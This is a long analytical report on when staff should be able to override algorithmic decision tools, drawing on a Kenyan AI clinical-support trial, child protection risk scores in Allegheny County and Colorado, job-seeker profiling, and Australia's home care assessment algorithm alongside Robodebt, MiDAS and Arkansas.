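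*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial of the tool's effect on patients' health, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

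The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a lot to expect when only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians read 2,000 records and judged that the clinicians with the tool produced better diagnoses and treatment plans.

The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%.

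### Where clinicians improved on a tool

Clinicians did best when they knew a simple fact that the tool had misread or lacked. The first version of AI Consult flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, a clinician can override such advice without being good at forecasting. A nurse who is worried about a patient despite a low NEWS2 score has less certain information, but she can examine the patient again.

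Having time to investigate a disagreement also seems to matter. The lung cancer radiologists made time for this, though it had drawbacks. In the 2025 Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and most of the extra time came in visits where the tool ran many checks. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in that trial may have had less time to act on warnings, although the two studies measured different periods and different patients.

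Penda also found that the timing of warnings caused problems that had little to do with the quality of the medical advice. When it tested warnings that appeared as a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Staff who wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine could do even less. In another early version, acknowledging one red warning could trigger the next check before the clinician had finished typing, causing a string of pointless pop-ups.

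Follow-up by managers may explain some of the difference between the Penda studies. In 2025, unresolved red warnings halved after the coaching began. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians often followed its advice only in part. But a manager who rewards clinicians for clearing warnings also rewards them for agreeing with the few that are wrong. Penda's panel is a better model because it judged the advice and the clinician's response separately. A hospital could do the same with a small random sample of alerts each month, including some that staff dismissed, and use the results to decide whether to retrain staff or change the alert threshold.

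## What happens when caseworkers use risk scores and profiles

Checking past decisions is harder in child protection than in a hospital. An agency that decides not to visit a family may never learn whether the child was safe, and a visit may itself change what happens to the child. Researchers have therefore had to rely on other evidence, including a software fault and hospital records. Their results are more favourable to staff discretion than those of the bail research, although some of the difference arises because the studies compared different things.

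### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When a teacher or relative calls the county's hotline, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

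*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which used demographic data and records of child welfare cases, crime, behavioural health treatment and public benefits. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. A second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the benefits data and added birth records.

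If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The tool was therefore advisory for most reports and set a default for those with the highest foster care scores. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score, and the studies of staff decisions exclude these.

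### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing wrong scores for some families. Database queries had returned zeros for facts that were on record, so a family with a long history could appear to have very little. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether staff follow wrong scores. They recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which staff had a choice.

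Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. If they had blindly followed the display, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The additional visits reflected more than general caution, because investigators found reason to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

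Staff caught scores that were too high less consistently, and mainly at the top of the range. They overrode the mandatory label, choosing not to investigate, in 34% of all cases that carried it and 43% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

These figures look less favorable under the earlier formula for overrides. If the correct label is treated as the right answer, the overrides fixed more mistakes than they introduced only if at least 40% of the labels were mistaken. The real share was probably lower, since most scores were about right. But this test is harsh, because a high score did not mean that a family needed a visit. The county might have investigated the family recently, or the caller might have described something that was not abuse.

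Staff took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label.

Screeners could compensate for the fault because they still had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which contained the history missing from the score. They may have done so without noticing that any score was wrong, because a screener who read the file and formed her own view would often have made a decision consistent with the correct score. The study is therefore good evidence that staff with access to the original records can make up for missing data, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool whose data are complete. Staff who had only a summary produced by the same faulty queries would have had little chance of doing either.

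### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those the tool alone would have produced if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more. They originally reported that workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows their revised figures. Its last row uses their counts of children with the mandatory label to show what a stricter automatic rule would have done.

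| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison has the same weakness as one between a lenient judge and a harsh bail tool, because the overall rates differ. Using the tool alone at the threshold of 15 would have led to investigations of 59% of Black and white children combined, whereas staff investigated 47%. The last row shows that a rule based on the mandatory label would have led to investigations of only 27% and still produced a gap of 11.7 points. A tool set to match the staff's rate would therefore probably have had a gap of between 12 and 18 points, so the main finding still holds.

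The gap in the workers' decisions was almost as small before they had the tool, so they mostly avoided a disparity that automation would have introduced, rather than reducing an existing one. Cheng and colleagues cite a county-commissioned evaluation that found the tool reduced racial disparities in investigation rates, though it may have widened them in accuracy.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group of children may need more help. The accuracy comparison does not settle this either, because its result reversed when the data were revised. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the revised analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also warn that an investigation can affect whether a child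 enters foster care, which is one of the outcomes used to judge the prediction.

GroupLens' blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one way the workers' reasoning differed from the tool's. A worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool used criminal history as a predictor. If police and courts have treated Black families more harshly, disregarding old records would narrow the racial gap, even if the worker was not thinking about race.

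### Learning the tool's limits

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They asked the workers to think aloud as they reached a decision. How much the workers relied on the risk score depended on what else they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do, pressure from the organisation, and whether they thought the tool was predicting the right thing.

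A call screener has to decide whether a child needs a visit now, but the tool predicts events over the next two years. A family may be likely to come to the county's attention again because it is poor and in constant contact with public services, even if the latest call describes nothing dangerous.

The county had told workers little about how the tool calculated its scores. According to Saxena and Guha, who summarise the study, workers were surprised by some scores and played a collaborative "game" to learn more about how the tool behaved. The game can teach workers which facts seem to raise a score, but it is a poor substitute for testing. Workers may build a convincing theory from the few surprising scores they remember, and they rarely learn what later happened to a family they left alone.

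Five years after the launch, many workers still regarded the tool as a source of tension and a missed opportunity. They also had little time to think about a strange score. During an hour and a half of observation, two supervisors made 14 decisions with the tool, or about one every six minutes. The study shows how these people reasoned, but the sample was small, and workers may have been more careful than usual with a researcher beside them.

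### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report the best evidence on whether a child protection tool helps children. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomized whether staff could see a score for each household, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out the caller's allegation, looked up the family's history and had to agree whether to investigate. When a score was available, a team member, usually the supervisor, read it out. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%.

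The Colorado tool had no mandatory label and made no recommendation. Its score summarised the family's past, nearly all of which staff could look up, and did not use the new allegation. The team had to consider the score alongside what the caller had just reported. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it.

The trial measured harm with hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial. This avoids part of the selective labels problem, because a hospital records an injury whether or not the county investigated the family. The control group had an average of 16.6 injury admissions per 100 children. Access to the tool reduced this by 3.4, or 21%.

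That estimate is promising but uncertain. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from seven fewer admissions per 100 children to a negligible increase. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit also improved, and the estimate for each of the six components was favorable. The researchers chose the components in advance, but not the method for combining them. They detected no change in how often people reported the children again or how often the authorities removed them from their homes.

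The evidence on disparities is weaker. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when caseworkers didn't have the tool, and about as likely when they did. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but these reductions could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result because of an error in using the statistical software.

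### Better choices that did not follow the score

Staff investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, and that share barely rose with the score in either group, so they did not help more children by investigating those with higher scores.

Seeing the score changed which children staff chose to investigate at a given level of predicted risk. Children whom staff decided not to investigate later had less harm recorded by hospitals if staff had seen their score. Random assignment had made the children with and without visible scores alike at the start, so this suggests that staff had become better at recognising which children could safely be left alone. When staff had seen the score, investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although the investigators did not normally know the score themselves.

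Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. When staff had a score, their meeting notes more often mentioned custody and siblings, and used words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that a reminder to consider family history would have helped as much as the score.

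There are good reasons not to visit every child with a high score. About 30% of children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. A lower-scoring child with a new injury could benefit more from a visit. Staff had to judge whether a visit would reduce the risk that the tool predicted.

The law did not allow a trial in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what might have happened in one. They ranked children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. They favoured the tool by assuming that children whom staff had visited, but who scored below the top 30%, would have been no worse off without a visit. They then tried different assumptions about how much the additional visits to high-scoring children would have helped.

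Under most plausible assumptions, staff with the tool did slightly better on child harm than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that staff with the tool would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Their evidence on equality is stronger, because the automatic rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without the tool.

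The county could also require investigations for the highest scores, much as Allegheny does. Staff without access to the tool had passed over some children with a score of 20 who later suffered serious harm, but staff with access missed much less of this harm. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped if staff never saw the scores, but would have added less once they did.

### When the tool adds work

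Saxena and Guha describe a much less successful arrangement at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin. Saxena did the fieldwork in Milwaukee (*Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, 2023), observing 80 team meetings over two years and interviewing 20 staff. One of the agency's tools, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), has 104 items on a child's needs and strengths and began as a way for professionals to share information about the child.

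The state also used CANS to recommend one of five levels of foster care and to calculate how much foster parents would receive. Staff told Saxena that they had to use the recommended placement, although children were more likely to do well with relatives. The calculation did not account for how many foster homes were available, so it could recommend a placement that did not exist. Caseworkers then had to find somewhere for the child to live and deal with a recommendation they could not carry out.

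In Colorado, staff received the score during a meeting they were already holding, and they entered no data to produce it. In Wisconsin, staff had to complete a long form, and the result affected money and placements as well as their understanding of the child. The Wisconsin staff also had no training in interpreting statistical uncertainty. These differences may matter more than whether a tool uses machine learning.

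The Wisconsin study did not compare children's outcomes with and without CANS, so it cannot show that the tool made placements worse overall. Saxena also interviewed mainly experienced staff, partly because most case managers left within two years. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers. Newer staff had less experience, so they might have found the form more useful or been less able to spot a bad recommendation.

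### Profiles of unemployed people

Employment offices use similar predictions to decide who should receive training or more of a caseworker's time. For a 2021 study in Denmark, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 caseworkers from different public services, then interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers thought AI could be valuable if it helped them make their case when asking managers for extra resources or explaining a placement to an unemployed person. Kawakami and colleagues cite related workshops in which data scientists concentrated on predicting long-term unemployment, while caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. These studies examined what caseworkers wanted and did not measure how well they would override a prediction.

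From 2014, job centres across Poland used a computer-scored questionnaire to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Allegheny's staff, by comparison, overrode about a third of the mandatory labels they saw.

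Polish staff may have accepted the profiles because they were short of time or worried about having to justify a change, so the figure does not prove that they trusted the profiles. The count would also miss cases where a staff member adjusted the answers until the software produced the profile she wanted. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

Austria's employment service planned to group jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work and concentrate its more expensive support on those in the middle. Counsellors would have made the final decision. The country's data protection authority blocked the national launch in 2020, before routine nationwide use could show how often counsellors would disagree with the software.

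### Why discretion looks better here than in bail

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the Allegheny and Colorado studies seem to support leaving decisions to staff. Much of this contrast arises because the researchers asked different questions. The bail study compared judges' decisions with those of a working tool. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff could cope with a broken one. The Colorado trial compared staff who saw a score with staff who did not. The part of that trial closest to the bail comparison is its simulated automatic rule, which had inconclusive results on child harm.

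Bail and child protection decisions also differ. A bail judge who released riskier people than the tool would have had usually made a mistake by the law's standard. A child protection worker has to consider whether an investigation would help. She can agree that a child is at high risk and still have a good reason not to send another investigator, so departing from the score is often part of her job.

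Staff in Colorado also knew about the new allegation, which the tool did not use, while the bail judges usually decided from a short report. Grimon and Mills think it may have helped that staff knew exactly what the score left out. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving some teams a score that includes the allegation and other teams a score that does not.

Working in a group may also have helped. Members of a Colorado team had to agree, so one could question another's reading of the score, whereas a judge decides alone. Disparities seemed to shrink more in larger teams on some measures, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the trial included no one working alone.

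Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation, because child welfare agencies, like judges, face severe criticism. Agencies are criticized both when they fail to protect a child and when they remove a child who then comes to harm. It is also unclear why overrides affected racial disparities differently. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with an early study of Kentucky bail decisions, in which judges' departures from the tool made outcomes more unequal.

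Experience may matter most in the long run. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's call screeners had learned to read the county's records before they had a score, and ask whether people hired later would catch the same errors. Bainbridge raised the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. A county could test this by giving staff hired before and after the score was introduced the same practice files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and comparing how many errors each group corrected.

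## What happens when staff cannot override the system

The Colorado trial could only simulate a tool that decided alone, because the law did not allow a real one. Australia has used such a tool in home care since 1 November 2025. The software sets how much support an older person can receive, and the staff who do the assessments cannot change the result.

The government introduced this everywhere at once, with no comparison group, so the evidence is much weaker than a trial would have provided. It consists mainly of complaints, official papers and an investigation.

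### How the Integrated Assessment Tool decides

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as personal care and cleaning for older people who want to stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the applicant and fills in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* tells assessors to record why the person needs an assessment, what support they already have, their health and how well they function. The form includes 11 clinically validated tests, for memory, mobility and depression among other things, which assessors use when relevant.

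One algorithm then applies rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place the person in one of eight funding levels, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level mistake changes the person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

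The department says it is not aware of any artificial intelligence in the assessments. The tool is a set of fixed rules, like Universal Credit's calculation, but its inputs are much more subjective. An assessor has to judge how much help someone needs to wash, rather than read their earnings from a payslip.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* notes that assessors still prepare the support plan and approve certain services, within the limits of the software's result. They can also override the result to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a move into residential care. But an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) told assessors not to use the override function for the decision that most applicants cared about, which was their level of continuing home support. Assessors could not, for example,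 use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

Assessments can go wrong for people with motor neurone disease, which progressively destroys the nerves that control movement and often kills within two or three years of diagnosis. Someone who can walk on the day of the assessment may be unable to a few months later. An assessor who knows the disease can predict this, but a form that mainly records present abilities will understate the person's future needs. SocialMag describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, and who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued that investigators should examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it.

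A diagnosis of motor neurone disease is close to Meehl's broken leg. It is easy to verify, and there is little doubt about which way it should change the decision, so even someone who generally distrusts overrides could allow one here. The disease is also common enough for designers to have foreseen it. A rule for it would help these patients without giving assessors any new power, but it would not help someone with a rarer disease that follows the same course.

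### Why the government removed the override

The government decided to remove the override before the tool was in full use. It made the decision in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, senators heard at a hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Officials also told senators they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

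The government's main defence is that the algorithm allows funding "to be allocated consistently to older people based on their clinical needs", in the words of departmental talking points from late 2025. The department has also argued that money for aged care is limited. With a fixed budget, an assessor who generously raises one applicant's level leaves less for people she has never met. In *Minister Butler, doorstop* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the new assessment system had also shortened waits and improved accuracy.

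These are reasonable arguments, much like those for binding staff to a benefits formula. But the government would need to show that assessors had often awarded different levels for the same needs, and that the algorithm's levels were closer to what people needed.

The claim about accuracy has little published support. Ideally, designers would assess many people, track the care they then received and check which amounts led to good results. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The article also says that the errors of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, but independent errors can partly cancel out. Its stronger point is that nobody has published a comparison between the tool's levels and people's later needs.

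The department often cites a trial of more than 22,000 assessments, which ran for three months from April 2023 to collect data for refining the classification. Taylor Fry, an analytics firm, then reviewed the data for the department, mainly to consider whether they were good enough to build a system that would work alongside funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm called it prudent to run such a system for a time before funding depended on it. It said its remit did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker.

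The review also shows that a large dataset can contain little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, so each scale had data from under 660 people. This was probably because most participants did not need those tests. But the people who do need them are more likely to be unusual cases, and the trial collected the least data on them.

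An algorithm is consistent in that it gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later found that the department had not verified whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This weakens the government's defence, because unreliable answers produce unreliable levels. It also weakens the case for restoring the override, which would give more power to assessors whose qualifications the department had not verified.

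The department could settle part of this cheaply. It could ask assessors to record their own choice of level before they see the algorithm's, without letting that choice affect the outcome. A panel of clinicians could then review a random sample of cases where the two differ. The department could also send two assessors separately to the same few hundred people. Older records might help too, because assessors already used the tool before November 2025 but had more freedom to depart from it.

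### The dispute in 2026

By April, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment, and the Ombudsman had begun an investigation. The Aged Care Guide later published the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. A further 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 had no legal standing to request a review.

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This figure cannot be used as the tool's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it, and anyone who received too much funding had no reason to complain. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have withdrawn because they obtained a new assessment and others because they were too ill or tired to continue.

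In June, Health Minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review of the tool. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that the review would not consider whether staff should be able to override the tool. The department did make it possible to correct errors in a completed assessment, which helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box but not if the answers are all correct and the result still makes no sense. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thought the change avoided the deeper questions about the tool.

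The change matches the department's view of the problem. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed wrong results to the information assessors entered. If that were the only cause, letting assessors correct the information would be the right remedy. But an assessor who believes a result is wrong could also use the function to change honest answers to raise the assessed level.

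There is no good evidence yet of how often Australian assessors do this, but it has happened elsewhere. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could receive welfare benefits. After local officials learned how the score worked, a suspiciously large number of households began to fall just on the eligible side of the line. Camacho and Conover attribute this mostly to local politics rather than compassion, but looking for clusters near the line would detect either. Australia could look for assessments that only just reach the next funding level, especially ones that someone edited afterwards.

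Checking for altered answers has become more important since 6 October, when the department published information about the classification algorithm. Outsiders can now look for mistakes and applicants can better understand their results, but assessors can also see which answer would be enough to move someone up a level. The risk that they will alter answers is still a poor reason to keep the rules secret.

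Meanwhile, the opposition had introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let assessors vary a result they judged inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate around the start of July against the votes of the governing Labor Party. That vote did not make it law, and Rae promised that the government would design its own form of oversight instead.

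UA.News, summarising *The Guardian*, reports that the government announced this alternative in July, while SocialMag gives the date as 16 October. Both may be right, since the industry body Ageing Australia, in a release that was online by 2 July, welcomed planned law changes that would allow human intervention when a funding level or priority was "clearly incorrect". The October announcement seems to have set out the review route in more detail. The route should open in January 2027, 14 months after the tool became binding, and only for exceptional circumstances.

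In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how the system turned answers into results. He also found that the trials and consultations the department relied on had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why critics say nobody trialled the algorithm, while the department points to 22,000 assessments.

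Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports Anderson's especially severe criticism that the department had not understood, and perhaps still did not understand, important parts of the law it had designed. One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that the officials who approve assessments could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's interests. The department noted this recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

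The Ombudsman's findings are strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but they do not show whether assessors would make better decisions overall if they could override it. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many were inappropriate, but he can only have based this on material such as complaints. A separate independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

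A Senate committee went further in an interim report with 19 recommendations, which Cedar News covered on 26 November in *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee wanted clinicians to be able to override both algorithms during the assessment, so that people would not have to wait for a later review. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says senators argued that the tool often underestimated need. The same article reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. Someone who wins a review after six months may still have to join that queue, though a quicker override would not increase the number of carers.

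### A change in the law that never reached the software

In home care, the rules took discretion away from staff, but the law behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising job seekers, required an official to use discretion. The software operated as if there were no such requirement.

People who receive unemployment payments in Australia usually have to attend appointments and apply for jobs. Under rules that began in 2018, those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good excuse first lose part of a payment, then a whole payment, and finally have their payments stopped for at least four weeks.

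Until 2022, cancellation was automatic at the last stage. Parliament then changed the law to require an official to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether to cancel. For someone who was homeless, for example, four weeks without money could be far too harsh, even if they had no good excuse for missing an appointment. Nobody added this decision to the software, which cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

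In these cases, an official first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the answer was no, the system applied the penalty. The official had answered that question correctly, but had no screen for deciding whether to impose the penalty. A complaint could easily miss this problem too, because a person who protested that she had been ill would be arguing about the excuse.

Ordinary quality checks are poor at finding this kind of error because they compare decisions with the procedure, and these decisions followed it. The system cancelled about 36 people's payments a month on average across the country, too few to cause alarm. The rate would not have looked odd either, since the system was applying the same rule as before. Only someone who compared the procedure with the amended statute could have seen that a step was missing.

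The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was responsible for the framework, while Services Australia paid and cancelled the benefits. The Ombudsman reported on the cancellations twice in 2025. In August, DEWR accepted all the recommendations of the first report in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In December, it noted in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that some of the remedies were a joint responsibility. Divided responsibility makes it easier for each agency to assume that the other has checked the law, though it does not explain the failure by itself.

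Although 964 is a small number compared with the millions of decisions such agencies make, a four-week gap in income is serious for someone with no savings. The usual argument for a binding tool, that it makes decisions consistent and predictable, fails here because the system consistently applied a rule that Parliament had repealed.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and Arkansas

Critics of the home care tool often compare it with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* objects that Robodebt sent notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor still interviews each applicant for home care. The difference matters because the assessor can notice an exception during the interview, but this also makes it more frustrating that the assessor has no power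 to act on it.

Under Robodebt, the government assumed that people earned money evenly through the year. The tax office had records of annual earnings, but benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as fortnightly income unless the person supplied better evidence.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation spreads her annual earnings of A$13,000 evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$6,500 while on benefits. The method works for someone with a steady wage, but people with steady wages seldom claim unemployment benefits, so most cases were exceptions.

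Before Robodebt, staff checked income discrepancies by getting payslips from employers, and handled about 20,000 a year. At its height, Robodebt produced about 20,000 a week, and claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from jobs they had left years before. Tribunal members ruled against the method from 2017. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

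The Ombudsman's report on home care found that the health department had not complied with two of that commission's recommendations. One was to explain automated decisions to people in plain language, give them a way to seek review, and give them access to the rules behind the decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The government has separately proposed general legislation on automated decisions.

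Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. It sometimes divided an employer's quarterly earnings figure evenly across the weeks, as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent questions to the claimant's online account. Many people had stopped checking that account after finding work, and MiDAS treated the missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

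Claimants' lawyers, a federal lawsuit and state auditors exposed the problem, and the agency stopped using fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and reversed 85% of them. It also reviewed about 22,600 in which staff had played some part and reversed 44%.

Human involvement may have prevented many mistakes, although the agency probably sent staff a different mix of cases from those the system decided alone. But even with staff involved, 44% of fraud accusations were wrong, which is unacceptable. Staff who see only a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire have little basis for a better decision.

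In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed each week. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a long questionnaire and fixed the hours for each group, on the assumption that people with similar answers needed similar amounts of care. The algorithm used only about 60 of the answers. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had been receiving 56 hours a week. The algorithm allowed her 32, and the nurse could not change that number.

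The programme covered several thousand people, many of whom lost hours while others gained them. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours. The litigation revealed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy as its designers had intended, an error that affected many more people than the plaintiffs. A state judge struck down the new method in 2018 because the government had not properly consulted the public.

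An override would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. In Arkansas, it would have let the nurse restore Dobbs's hours at once, although the coding error might then have stayed hidden for longer. The discretion that Parliament had required would have protected some of the 964 job seekers. In Robodebt, nobody could have judged 20,000 cases a week properly without the payslips. The method was also unlawful whether or not a person approved each debt, so the remedy was to stop using it.

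### Why scandals cannot give a failure rate

All these systems are well known because they failed. Courts, journalists and ombudsmen rarely investigate a binding system that gives acceptable results, so these cases cannot show how often binding systems fail.

If ten binding systems in a country failed badly and eight of the failures came to light, someone who read all the inquiries would learn about eight systems, all of them failures. The reports would be the same whether the country had 20 binding systems, 200 or 2,000, so she could not tell from them whether the rate of serious failure was 50%, 5% or 0.5%.

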